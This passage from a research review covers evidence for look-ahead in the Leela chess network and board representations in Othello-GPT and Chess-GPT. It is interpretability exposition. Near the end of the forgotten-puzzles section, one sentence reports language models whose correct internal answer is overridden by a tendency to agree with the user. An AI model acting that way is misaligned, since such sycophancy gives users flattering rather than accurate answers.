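A different group of heads may work out what the third move would achieve. By inspecting examples, Jenner and colleagues found 22 heads whose attention follows the moves of a knight, 27 that follow a bishop and 29 that follow a rook. They reasoned that if a rook is going to land on h4, the rook heads could carry information from h4 to the squares it would attack from there. To test this, they cut every link out of the third move's target square in the heads for the relevant piece, except the link to the piece's current square (d4 in the running puzzle). They kept that link so that the network could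 still represent the move. In 60% of the puzzles tested, the log odds fell by at least 1.5. Cutting the same links in heads for other pieces, or cutting links from a random square, had little effect.

The running puzzle illustrates this test but isn't part of the 60%, because its third move, rook to h4, ends the game. Jenner and colleagues used only puzzles whose best line continues after the third move, so that there were further consequences to work out.

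These heads probably also do much simpler jobs, and they may not follow the rules of chess exactly. In a newer Leela network, the Leela Chess Zero developers found a head that tracks which enemy pieces can reach a square. In one position, it treats a knight on d4 as able to jump to f6, which is illegal. The developers think the head takes a shortcut by picking out pieces that are of a type known to threaten the square and stand where some type of piece could reach it, without checking that the two types match.

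### Reading off the rook move

The last test asks whether the activations specify which move comes third. Jenner and colleagues trained a probe that copies the way L12H12 computes its attention weights. For the running puzzle, it takes the activations h(g6) at the first move's target and gives every square y a score:

score(y) = (U h(y)) · (V h(g6)) + c

U and V are learned matrices that compress the 768 numbers at a square to 32, and c is a learned constant. A softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities, and the probe is right if h4 has the highest probability. A second probe of the same form then uses h4 to predict the square the rook comes from.

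The first probe predicted the third move's target square from layer 12 activations with 92% accuracy on puzzles held out from its training. The same probe trained on a copy of T82 with random parameters was 15% accurate. The 92% is high partly because the filter had already removed puzzles with more than one plausible continuation.

The probe shows only that information about a specific future move is present in T82. Patching and cutting attention links show that T82 uses something at those squares, but it may not be what the probe reads. To connect the two results, one would change the future move along the direction the probe found and see whether T82 changes its present move to match. Filan asked about this in the podcast interview *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*. Jenner answered that removing the probe's direction often ruins the network's play, but so do many other changes of similar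 size, and that the team had no result in which the network switched to a chosen alternative. This is a significant omission because, in the pin experiment on the 270M network, a placebo direction had a larger effect than the real one.

Jenner told Filan that the effects tend to be large where they occur, but that some puzzles show none even after the filtering. The effects are much weaker when the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move. In those puzzles, cutting the one special link in L12H12 has less effect than cutting the other 4,095. Jenner also reports that the mechanisms are much rarer in random positions. He guesses that some look-ahead is always running but that simpler heuristics often determine the move without it.

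Still, these results are hard to explain unless the network uses future moves. The square that matters in the middle layers is also involved in the attention link that matters in layer 12 and in the move that the probe recovers. In the running puzzle, it is an empty square on the edge of the board.

### How far ahead

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests on the same network to the fifth and seventh moves. The count again includes both sides' moves, so the seventh move is the solver's fourth.

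Cruz reports that T82 can process information up to seven moves ahead, but the evidence for the seventh move is weak. On about 2,200 puzzles with seven-move solutions, a probe for the seventh move did only slightly better on T82 than on a random network, and patching that move's square had a small effect. The evidence for the fifth move is stronger. Patching its square clearly impaired the network in most of the five-move groups, though the size of the effect varied a lot with the type of puzzle.

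To find out what the effects depend on, Cruz sorted the puzzles by which of their moves land on the same square. L12H12 matters most when the first two moves share a square and the third goes elsewhere, as in the running puzzle, especially if the line ends in checkmate. When the second and third moves share a square instead, as when White recaptures, L12H12 carries no information back from the third move. Another head, L12H17, has more influence in lines without a checkmate.

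This pattern repeats later in the line of moves. When a capture and a follow-up elsewhere occur at moves three to five, L12H12 responds much as it does when they occur at moves one to three, and it carries information from the fifth move's square back to the first or third move's square. There are exceptions, but T82 generally seems to reuse a mechanism at different distances from the current position, which is more efficient than learning each long combination separately.

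Cruz also found information in T82 that has no visible use. Probes recovered the opponent's second and fourth moves with high accuracy, yet patching the squares of those moves had no significant direct effect. The fourth move was also harder to recover than the fifth. A player who calculates one move at a time has to choose the opponent's fourth move before finding the reply, so T82 probably doesn't work through the line step by step.

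### One line or several

The evidence so far concerns a single line of play, and Jenner and colleagues claim only look-ahead, not search. Jenner strongly suspects that the network sometimes compares several lines, but he also describes a simpler possibility: it examines one promising line and, if that turns out badly, plays a safe-looking move instead.

Cruz looked for puzzles in which T82 gives each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%, and each move begins a line with its own predictable reply and follow-up. Only about 600 of the more than four million Lichess puzzles qualified. In these puzzles, patching the square where one line's third move would land often made T82 more likely to play the other line's first move. Cruz concludes that the network considers several lines.

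This shows that T82 can hold two future lines at once and that each affects its choice. The evidence that it compares them is weaker than it looks, because the probabilities of all legal moves have to add up to 1. Anything that makes B less attractive therefore raises the probability of A, even if the network evaluates each line independently. Cruz's results suggest that it does, since in these puzzles L12H12 carried information from the third move to the first within each line and hardly any between them.

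Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a similar separation in BT4, a newer and larger Leela network, in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. They broke its activations down into many simple features, such as "an enemy rook defends this square", each active on only a few squares at a time. For each of the network's two most probable moves, they identified the 100 features that most affected the move's probability. On average the two sets overlapped by only 7%, and by less than 2% when one move was clearly more probable. Switching off a feature strongly affected later features for the same move but had little effect on those for the other. Lin and colleagues call this parallel reasoning. The design of the output stage makes this separation easier, because it scores each move using only the squares where the move starts and ends.

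The network may evaluate several moves in parallel and compare them only in the final softmax. Whether to call that search is partly a matter of taste. A chess program that scored every move by following it to the end of a line and then picked the highest score would be searching. Nobody has shown that Leela's scores reflect the outcomes of lines in this way.

One position that Lin and colleagues studied suggests that Leela networks sometimes don't look ahead. White can checkmate immediately by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen, but BT4 gave this move a probability of 28.8% and preferred a pawn capture, at 35.8%. When Lin and colleagues removed a white pawn on g2 that plays no part in the mate, the probability of the queen move rose to 91.7%. They trace the error to features that overvalue defence. Leela networks get almost every mate in one right, so this lapse is rare, but a search that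 looked even one move ahead would find the mate with or without the pawn.

The most direct hint that the network compares options is unpublished. Jenner told Filan about hand-made positions with two ways to start a winning attack. When his team interfered with either first move alone, the network's evaluation of the position stayed high. When they interfered with both, it dropped by more than the sum of the separate effects. This is the expected pattern if the evaluation depends on the better of the two options. The team never found an automatic way to generate many such positions, so the result rests on a handful of examples.

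Even a proper search would not make Leela an optimizer as Hubinger and colleagues define the term, because their definition also requires an explicit representation of the objective. Jenner thinks it quite unlikely that T82 contains a general search procedure that could be given a different goal. He adds that one couldn't tell from his results whether the network is trying to win or pursuing some other aim that usually goes along with winning.

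### Or just longer patterns?

When Jenner and colleagues announced their results online, a commenter argued that even "look-ahead" was too strong a term and that T82 has instead learned multi-move patterns. On this view, it first learns that a knight move to g6 is often good when the enemy king is on h8, another piece covers g8 and a rook can reach the edge of the board. With more training it learns the exceptions, such as when Black has a bishop on d2 that can drop back to h6 and block the check, or a knight on g2 that guards h4.

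A network that relies on patterns would produce the same experimental results. Its pattern would include the condition that h4 be available to the rook, so patching h4 would disrupt the pattern, and the network would need some way to move that information to g6. According to the commenter, this network and one that looks ahead would behave differently in new situations. Suppose no game in the training data included a piece blocking the rook's check. A network that looks ahead could still find the block by combining information about how bishops move and what stops a check. A network that relies on patterns would play the knight move without anticipating the reply.

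Jenner replied that a table of patterns and a general algorithm are two ends of a spectrum. A network might learn about the block only for a rook on h4, or for rooks anywhere on that file, or for all rooks, or for bishops as well, or for attacks on a queen as much as on a king. Each step makes it more like a general algorithm. He placed Leela somewhere in the middle, citing in particular its attention heads, which seem to have the same function across a wide range of positions.

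In September 2024 the critic followed up with a test. Besides its move probabilities, Leela outputs its chances of winning, drawing and losing. A player who finds the first move of a forced mate by calculating the mate also knows they are winning. If Leela finds the move but outputs a low chance of winning, it probably found the move without calculating the mate.

The critic collected chess problems by human composers, who like solutions that are hard to guess, and kept 1,895 in which White has exactly one winning move. Leela chose the right first move in slightly more than half of them. Three things then spoke against calculation:

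- Leela found the first move of long mates more often than that of short ones, whereas a player who calculates finds long mates harder.
- Its estimated chance of winning averaged about 40% when it had the right move and about 30% when it didn't, and for the solved mates the length made no difference.
- When White was far behind in material, the estimate fell to about zero even in problems that Leela had solved.

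The finding about length is the weakest of these. The critic's own explanation is that composers of short problems have to put all the surprise into the first move, which would make short problems harder to guess. The win estimates are harder to dismiss, because a network that had found a forced mate should not evaluate the position as lost just because it is a rook down.

Jenner replied that Leela mostly hadn't calculated the mates. He thinks these problems are so difficult that the network often picks the right first move only because it looks natural. His own dataset excludes such cases, because the weak network would also have found a natural-looking move. The critic had considered a similar filter, but worried that people would accuse him of picking only problems that suit his conclusion.

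By the end, Jenner and the critic disagreed less than their titles suggest. The critic accepted that the data fit a mixture in which the network relies mostly on pattern recognition and look-ahead occasionally helps, but held that calculation can't account for a substantial part of Leela's strength. Jenner found it quite plausible that look-ahead contributes only a small part of that strength, though he didn't think the test ruled out a larger contribution. He also expects most of the network's parameters to store knowledge and patterns.

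The later evidence doesn't clearly favour either side. One head handles a capture at move three much as it handles one at move one, which is hard to explain if the network has only memorised separate combinations. But Cruz also built some simple positions with two different mates in two, which don't seem to occur in the Lichess puzzles, and T82 sometimes chose neither mate, the kind of failure the critic would predict. Cruz says that his experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

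Look-ahead, as used here, requires only that a represented future step influence the present choice. The evidence that T82 does this is good, but only within a narrow set of sharp positions. The pattern objection does little to weaken that claim, because a pattern that contains the rook's arrival on h4 and makes the knight move more likely would count as look-ahead. The objection does undermine the stronger claim that T82 has a general procedure for working out consequences and could apply it to positions unlike any in its training. Jenner and colleagues never described such a procedure, and they list the lack of a precise algorithm among the main limits of their work.

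The critic and Jenner still disagree about whether there is a threshold between using stored patterns and searching. The critic believes a network that acquires a real search algorithm should start to discard its stored patterns because they become redundant, as happens in small networks on some toy problems. He thinks this never happened in Leela. Jenner sees no such turning point between a look-up table and a brute-force search. The critic proposed retraining Leela on "helpmates", problems in which both sides cooperate to get Black checkmated. He reasoned that an algorithm for looking ahead should carry over to helpmates, but patterns about good play should not. Jenner expected Leela to learn helpmates faster than a new network, but mostly because of its patterns. He could not think of an experiment for which he and the critic would clearly predict different results.

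## Chess puzzles that Leela solves internally but answers wrongly

Jenner and colleagues tested for look-ahead only in puzzles that T82 answers correctly. When T82 gets a puzzle wrong, it may have missed the winning line, or found it and still chosen another move. In *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read a provisional move from each of T82's layers and found that earlier layers sometimes have the right move when the final output doesn't. A later version of their paper, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, argues that in these cases the look-ahead works but a learned preference for safe moves overrides it.

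### Reading a move from every layer

Their method is the logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced for language models in 2020. It feeds the activations after some layer straight into the network's output stage, as if that layer had been the last. In most language models this is easy, because each layer only adds its results to the residual stream. T82 also rescales the whole stream after each addition. If x stands for the numbers at one square, each layer makes two updates:

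x ← Norm(αx + attention output)

x ← Norm(αx + feed-forward output)

Here α is a fixed number, the feed-forward part processes each square separately, and Norm brings the numbers to a standard scale and multiplies each by a learned factor. Sandmann and colleagues kept the later layers' rescalings and set only their attention and feed-forward outputs to zero, because skipping those layers entirely would give the output stage numbers in a form it doesn't normally receive. The output stage then turns the numbers for the 64 squares into move probabilities as usual.

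Some other versions of the lens train a small translator between the middle layers and the output. It learns to reproduce the network's final answer, which would hide the disagreements Sandmann and colleagues were looking for.

The researchers then held a tournament in which each layer counted as a separate player and its top move was the one played, with 400 games per pairing. T82's layers are numbered 0 to 14.

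| Move read after | Rating |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 8 | 1030 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Layer 14 (full network) | 2268 |

The rating rises by only 124 points between layers 5 and 11, then by 1,151 in the last three layers. The jump starts where head L12H12 carries information about the third move to the first move's square. The middle layers may still do important work during the plateau, because the lens detects only information that the output stage can already use. The output stage can make little use of information about a future rook move while that information is stored at h4.

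A late jump also occurs in the smallest Maia-3, a network that imitates people. In the first part of *Fork Around and Find Out*, Litman (2026) applied the lens to 500 knight forks, and the forking move's score most often passed a chosen threshold in the sixth of eight layers. This is only a correlation, and it concerns forks rather than future moves.

T82's ranking of the moves also settles late. The early rankings correlate negatively with the final one, and the correlation stays low until about layer 12. In GPT-2, an early language model, the ranking of possible next tokens approaches the final ranking at a nearly steady rate from layer to layer. In one puzzle that T82 solves, the winning knight sacrifice ranks first at layer 6, drops below a losing queen check at layers 9 and 10 and below a rook move at layer 12, and finishes first with 87.5%.

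### Forgotten puzzles

A forgotten puzzle is one in which the right first move has the highest probability at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues looked for them among about 900,000 Lichess puzzles, using a filter much like the one Jenner and colleagues used. The small, weak network had to give the right move a probability below 5% and the opponent's reply one above 70%. T82 had to give each of the solver's later moves a probability above 50% after the earlier moves had been played. The filter left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, and 23,601 solved ones for comparison. Forgotten puzzles also occur in other Leela networks of different sizes.

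In 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the right move is a capture, a check or a sacrifice. In 68.3%, T82 plays a quiet move instead.

In the paper's main example, Black can force checkmate by capturing on f1 with the queen. The probability of this move is 60.3% after layer 11 and 88.3% after layer 12. It then drops to 30.6% after layer 13 and 5.8% in the final output, which gives a higher probability to retreating the queen to c8.

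The same example shows why the definition calls for caution. The queen capture is already the top move after layer 0, with 45.7% of the probability, far too early for the look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues described. At that layer the network gives 98% of the probability to the queen's four available captures, so the "solution" is just one of several captures. The other three lose their probability only in later layers. A correct move that leads at an intermediate layer may therefore be a lucky guess, and only further tests can show whether look-ahead contributed to it.

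The value head estimates the chances of a win, draw and loss. When Sandmann and colleagues ran it on the positions that follow the candidate moves, it favoured the one after the right move in 97.0% of forgotten puzzles. This doesn't by itself show that the network had the answer at the puzzle position, because playing the move on the board does the first step of the look-ahead for it. At the puzzle position itself, the value head gives an average winning chance of 21.6% for forgotten puzzles, compared with 63.0% for solved ones. In the queen example, it gives 1.4% before the capture and 99.8% after it.

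The critic of the Leela results took this kind of mismatch as a sign that the network hasn't calculated the win. Sandmann and colleagues offer a milder reading. Averaging the value head's estimates for the next positions, weighted by T82's move probabilities, gives 23.0%, so the low estimate fits the moves T82 would play. This consistency between the two outputs doesn't make the estimate right. The value head learned from games in which a search chose the moves, and a search nearly always finds the win in these puzzles. So if the middle layers have computed that the position is won, most of that information doesn't reach the value head either.

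### The look-ahead tests on wrong answers

To find out whether look-ahead was involved, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the patching, attention and probing experiments on forgotten puzzles. They changed one criterion. The right move's probability is already low in many forgotten puzzles, so they required an altered position to lower the move's log odds by at least 1 instead of bringing its probability below 10%.

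The results resembled those for solved puzzles. Patching the target squares of the first move and of later moves had unusually large effects. Zeroing L12H12's link from the third move's square to the first move's square lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. In 61.6% of puzzles, this link had a larger effect than the head's other 4,095 links combined. In the queen example, zeroing it lowered the right move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. Probes recovered the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. Of four other heads that Cruz had linked to look-ahead, two behaved like L12H12 and two had no visible effect.

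These tests show that information about future moves still supports the right move in the final output, but not that it made the move rank first earlier in the network. To test this, Sandmann and colleagues cut the link in head L12H12 and read the move after layer 13. They used 2,068 puzzles in which the right move ranked first at that layer without the cut and patching had given signs of look-ahead. Cutting the link displaced the right move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the head's other links instead and 5.8% when they cut only the strongest other link. When they also cut the corresponding link in a head that partly backs up L12H12, the figure rose from 29.9% to 44.4%.

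This is the paper's best evidence that look-ahead produces some of the answers T82 later drops. The percentages are lower bounds because information about the third move can reach the first move's square by other routes.

### A preference for safe moves

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour caution. To measure this they used Stockfish 8, an old version of the engine that still evaluated positions with formulas written by people, including formulas for king safety and threats. For a concept c and a layer's move probabilities P, they computed the average change that a move would bring:

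preference for c = Σ P(m) · [c(after m) − c(before m)]

The sum runs over all legal moves m. On 10,000 positions from computer games, the early and middle layers favoured moves that make threats and expose the opponent's king. Later layers shifted towards moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. Sandmann and colleagues call these tendencies safety priors, meaning learned defaults that work in most positions.

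The researchers then steered the network against these concepts. For each concept, they calculated the direction in the activations that, averaged over ordinary positions, most increases the final output's preference for it. They added or subtracted that direction at all 64 squares. The best setting made T82 give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. It applied the change after layer 13, at half the average size of the activations, which is large.

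They had chosen this setting using the 10,000 puzzles from Ruoss and colleagues, where it raised the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.4%. The same setting, without further adjustment, recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles outside that set.

The correct move loses its lead in the late layers, but not always in the same one. In 43.7% of forgotten puzzles, it still ranks first after layer 13 and is overtaken only in the last layer, where the feed-forward part seems to cause most of the change in ranking. In the rest, it has already been overtaken by the end of layer 13. Removing the last layer would make the network weaker overall, because that layer adds about 600 rating points. The move read after layer 13 is also wrong in 23.3% of the puzzles that the full network solves.

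### Is the training objective to blame?

T82 learned to match the results of a search rather than to solve puzzles. If the search would also have chosen the safe move, T82's wrong answer would be an accurate imitation of it.

To check whether the training objective was at fault, Sandmann and colleagues ran the search on every forgotten puzzle, using the settings that had produced T82's training data. The resulting training targets put an average of 93.1% of their weight on the right move and ranked it first in 99.4% of puzzles. Measured by T82's training loss, the output after layer 13 was closer to the target than the final output was in 77.5% of cases. They conclude that the fault lies in the network rather than the objective, since training would have favored the solution if these positions had come up.

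That conclusion holds for the labels, but training lowers the average loss over all positions, and a preference for safety presumably helps in most of them. The same objective that would have corrected T82 on these puzzles probably also produced this preference, and T82 fails them because it applies the preference where it doesn't help.

In normal use, Leela's search corrects most of these errors. The full engine plays the right move in 53.7% of forgotten puzzles when it can examine 8 positions, 92.0% with 128, and 99.1% with 2,048.

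### A dropped answer, or just more aggression?

More aggressive play by T82 could explain the 71.7% recovery. Puzzle solutions are nearly always sharp moves, so a more aggressive T82 should solve more puzzles whether or not it had already computed the answers.

Sandmann and colleagues compared their directions with 50 random ones, which helped much less. As in the pin experiment, other chess concepts are a stricter comparison, and some of them also improved the solve rate. But when they split the puzzles randomly in half 200 times, each time choosing the best concept on one half for use on the other, the chosen concept was always related to safety.

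Another question was whether a concept like "threats" merely stands for captures and checks. Concepts that better separated these moves from others tended to steer better, with correlations of about 0.4. Three of the four safety-related concepts steered clearly better than this tendency predicts, while the fourth, the safety of T82's own king, did only slightly better.

Steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had ever solved, which is the hardest result to reconcile with the override explanation. It solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles in the same set. Steering gained 519 puzzles altogether and lost 129, and the percentages imply that roughly 240 of the 519, nearly half, had no earlier correct answer that the lens could detect. The right move may have been represented in some of these puzzles without ever ranking first. Still, a general push towards aggression is a plausible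 explanation for much of the effect, and the higher success rate on forgotten puzzles would be partly expected if the right move was already closer to ranking first in them.

An experiment with early steering points the other way, though not decisively. Steering T82 after layer 2 towards exposing the enemy king recovered 240 forgotten puzzles. The right move's probability stayed close to its usual values through the middle layers, and about three quarters of the gain came in the last layer. The steering apparently weakened the late override rather than helping the network find a better solution earlier. But a general preference for attacking moves that takes effect in the last layer would produce much the same results. Testing the steered network in whole games, where quiet moves are often best, would help show how indiscriminately the steering favours attacking moves.

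The steering results therefore make it likely that T82 gets many of these puzzles wrong because of caution, but they can't show that the moves it gave up came from look-ahead. The evidence for that comes from cutting the links. The right move ranked first after layer 13 in 3,781 forgotten puzzles, which were not preselected for signs of look-ahead. Cutting the links in both heads removed it from first place in 32.2% of them, or about 1,200 puzzles, compared with 8.4% for a control cut. So T82 does sometimes find the right move by looking ahead and then play another, but how often it does so among the 8,648 puzzles is much less certain.

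Even the smaller number is enough to show that a planner inside a network does not always determine the network's output. Someone who had found only the look-ahead mechanism would wrongly expect T82 to play the winning move in these puzzles, and someone who had seen only T82's answers would conclude that it could not find the winning line. Sandmann and colleagues point to related findings in language models, where a correct answer is readable in the middle layers but is then overridden by false examples in the prompt or a tendency to agree with the user. A fairly small change could also cause an ability that is usually overridden to determine the output. In T82, adding one direction after layer 13 changed the answer in most of the forgotten puzzles.

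## Board states inside models trained on game transcripts

Leela receives the whole board as input each time it chooses a move. A language model trained on game transcripts receives only a list of moves, so it would have to work out where the pieces are before it could plan. Most of what researchers have found inside such models concerns tracking the current board, which is necessary for planning but is not itself planning.

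*Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) proposed studying language models through chess transcripts, because the true board is always known and chess notation lets researchers ask about it with simple prompts. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues went further by looking for the board inside a model, using the simpler game of Othello.

### Othello from a list of moves

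In Othello, black and white take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the same colour. The trapped discs then change colour.

Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer model, to predict the next token in 20 million games of random legal moves. They did not give it the rules or any information about which squares are neighbours. The model has 60 possible tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. The four centre squares have no token because they start out full.

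A short opening shows why this is difficult. Li and colleagues use letters for rows and numbers for columns. Black begins with discs on D4 and E5, and white with discs on D5 and E4. Black plays C5, which traps the white disc on D5 between two black discs and turns it black. White now has only the disc on E4 and can legally play C4, C6 or E6.

Someone who remembered where each player had put discs but forgot about the flip would think D5 was still white and list white's replies as B5, C4, D3, E6 and F5. Three of these are illegal, and the list leaves out C6, which white can play only because D5 has turned black. If white plays C6, D5 turns white again. The disc has then changed colour twice, although D5 does not appear in the transcript, "C5 C6".

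Othello-GPT's top prediction was an illegal move in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% before training. To check for memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy without the games that open with C5, about a quarter of the possible games. Its error rate was still 0.02%.

### Reading the board

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer, only slightly better than the 27% or so that linear probes got wrong on an untrained network. Probes with an extra nonlinear layer had an error rate as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board, but in a nonlinear form.

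Othello-GPT's representation of the board turned out to be linear. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) relabelled the discs as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player to move. A linear probe then classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with about 75% for colours. The rules are the same for both players, so a model that stores the board this way can use one procedure for both. Colours are harder for a linear probe to recover because "mine" means black on odd moves and white on even ones, and a weighted sum can't make that switch. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that the linear probe works even on an Othello-GPT with a single layer.

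An untrained network is a weak baseline for these probes, because much of the board follows from who placed each disc and where. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, October 2026) measured how well a classifier could predict disc colours if it was given who had placed each disc but never computed a flip. It got 80% right. The linear colour probe got only 74%, so its score is no evidence that the model computes flips.

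With "mine" and "yours" as the labels, the classifier without flips scored 81% and the linear probe 99%. Garg expresses such results as the share of the available room that a probe recovers:

(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Here the baseline is the score without flips, and the maximum is 100%, because the moves fully determine the board. The linear probe closes 92% of the gap between the two (slightly more if calculated from the rounded scores). The reanalysis therefore rules out the colour probe as evidence but supports the claim by Nanda and colleagues that Othello-GPT keeps track of flips in a linear form.

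### Editing the board

Li and colleagues also tested whether the model uses this board. They took a partial game, kept its list of moves the same, and adjusted the activations until the probe indicated a different disc on one chosen square. If the model's predictions depend on its internal board, they should fit the edited board rather than the real one.

For a board with N legal moves, Li and colleagues compared those moves with the model's N most probable predictions, counting as errors the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it missed. Over 1,000 test cases, the unedited model's predictions averaged 2.68 errors when compared with the legal moves on the altered board. After the edit, the average was 0.12. On another 1,000 altered boards, which no sequence of legal moves can produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The training games can't have contained these boards, so the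 model can't have memorised what to play on them.

Nanda and colleagues got similar results with a simpler edit. They added the "mine" or "yours" direction for one square to the activations, which left an average of 0.10 errors. They could also erase a disc, which left 0.02 errors.

The edits to Othello-GPT's activations are stronger evidence than most steering results, because an arbitrary change would be very unlikely to add and remove exactly the right moves from the model's predictions. They show that the model contains information about the current board and uses it to predict moves.

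They don't show that it plans, and its training gave it no reason to. Random legal play contains no plans to copy.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and had them produce two moves in a row, which they describe as a test of longer-term planning. After training on all the random games, the models made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time when producing one move and 2.8% to 6.2% of the time when producing two. But a model can choose a legal move, update its board and then choose another without having considered the second move in advance, so the test measures how well a model tracks the board. By contrast, Jenner and colleagues altered information inside Leela at the square of a future move and found that its present choice changed.

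### A bag of local rules

A person would reconstruct an Othello position by replaying the game move by move. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need about one layer per move to do this, but Othello-GPT has eight layers for games of up to 60 moves. It must therefore compute the board in some other way.

Researchers who examined OthelloGPT's neurons in 2024 proposed that the model uses many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) cites one rule that the earlier work had traced to a single neuron. If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron shifts the model's representation of the board towards showing B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This is likely but not certain to be correct, since the disc on A4 might have captured along a diagonal and left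 the column unchanged. When it is wrong, something else in the network has to correct the representation.

Singh and colleagues searched automatically for neurons that respond to specific patterns on the board. For each neuron, they fitted a small decision tree, a series of up to four yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict how strongly the neuron responds. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in response for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Some of these neurons respond when a particular move is legal along a particular diagonal.

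Singh and colleagues tested the neurons by switching off those associated with one line, such as a diagonal, and measuring the probability of the move that this line makes legal. For squares outside the middle of the board, the probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases. When a different line made the same move legal, this happened in only 0.76% of cases. So the neurons respond to particular lines, and the model uses these neurons. But most moves kept at least 1% of their original probability, which means the trees don't capture the whole mechanism. Singh and colleagues also mention circuits found by other researchers that carry changes of ownership from move to move and don't fit an explanation based on local rules.

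Nanda and colleagues found another sign that the model has more than one way to predict legal moves. Late in the game, it often predicts them correctly at an earlier layer than the one where its representation of the board is complete. Few squares are empty by then and many of those are legal, so a shortcut may be enough. But editing the board representation still changes late-game predictions correctly, with an average of 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without the edit.

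The bag of rules is compatible with an internal board, since some of the rules build the board and others, like those in layer 5, use it to determine legal moves. But the rules count against the more ambitious claim that the model learned how Othello works in general. The flipping rule fits in one sentence and is the same everywhere on the board, whereas the model seems to have learned many special cases of it. As with Leela, the dispute is mostly about how general the procedure is. A set of special cases is more likely to have gaps where the training data were sparse.

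### Is the board coherent?

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) looked for such gaps in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They first showed that predicting legal moves can be a very weak test. Suppose players drop discs into seven columns, each of which holds 1,000 discs, until every column is full. A model that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, will pick a legal one in more than 99% of states.

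Their tests therefore use longer continuations. In Othello, the openings C5, C6, D6 and D6, C6, C5 lead to the same board. The "compression" test checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after both, as a model with a coherent board should. The "distinction" test checks whether the model can identify continuations that are legal on one board but not on another. Precision is the share of the model's distinctions that are correct, and recall is the share of the true distinctions that it makes.

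Vafa and colleagues also tested the effect of detours. While the model played out a game, they sometimes replaced its move with another legal one and checked whether the rest of the game stayed legal. They ran all these tests on the random-games model, on another that Li and colleagues had trained on human championship games, and on transformers trained to give turn-by-turn directions between places in Manhattan.

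| Training data | Compression | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall | Valid with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 97% |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 5% |
| Manhattan, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Manhattan, random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 100% |

The model trained on random games passes almost perfectly, which makes it unlikely that its local rules leave serious gaps. The model trained on championship games fails, although its games stay legal when nobody interferes.

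The compression test itself may account for some of that failure. Its boards came from random games, which look nothing like championship play. A model that predicts experts' moves may also be right to give different predictions for the same board, because the order of earlier moves can reveal something about the players. Neither point explains the illegal moves after a detour. The championship model was also trained on roughly 110,000 games, compared with 20 million for the other model, so the comparison doesn't show whether the problem was too little data or too little variety.

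The Manhattan result is more relevant to planning because the model trained on shortest routes appeared to plan. It found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of start and destination, but when Vafa and colleagues randomly replaced a tenth of its turns with other valid ones, only 8% of its routes were valid. Copying good routes had taught it little about what to do after a detour, so anyone who judged it only by its ordinary routes would greatly overestimate the map it had learned.

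In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that has learned Othello uses the board when it learns something new. They labelled each board 0 or 1 at random, fine-tuned models on a few labelled games, and checked whether the models gave the same answer for different games that lead to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.703 and an untrained one scored 0.708, so Othello training gave no advantage on this measure. The trained transformer was also worse than the untrained one at giving different answers for different boards (0.624 compared with 0.843).

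The trained models tended to treat two boards alike if they had the same legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned models to output the board, the predicted boards often had wrong discs but still implied the right legal moves. They conclude that the models recover "enough of" the board to work out which moves are legal.

This conflicts less than it seems to with the 99.6% accuracy that Nanda and colleagues found. If errors on different squares were independent, 99.6% accuracy per square would give a completely correct board only about 77% of the time. The two experiments also used different models. The ones that Vafa and colleagues trained in 2025 may have been weaker, since they report that the top prediction was legal about 90% of the time in one place and nearly 100% in another. Most importantly, the fine-tuning experiment tests whether the model readily uses its board representation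 to learn a new task, which a probe can't show. A model could represent the board well enough to predict legal moves and still fail to use that representation for a new purpose, which would limit how flexibly it could plan.

### Chess-GPT

The poor results on championship Othello games raised the possibility that models learn to represent the board accurately only when trained on random play. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, tested this with 16 million human chess games from Lichess, 120 times as many games as in the human Othello dataset. His model, Chess-GPT, reads game transcripts such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3" one character at a time and predicts the next character.

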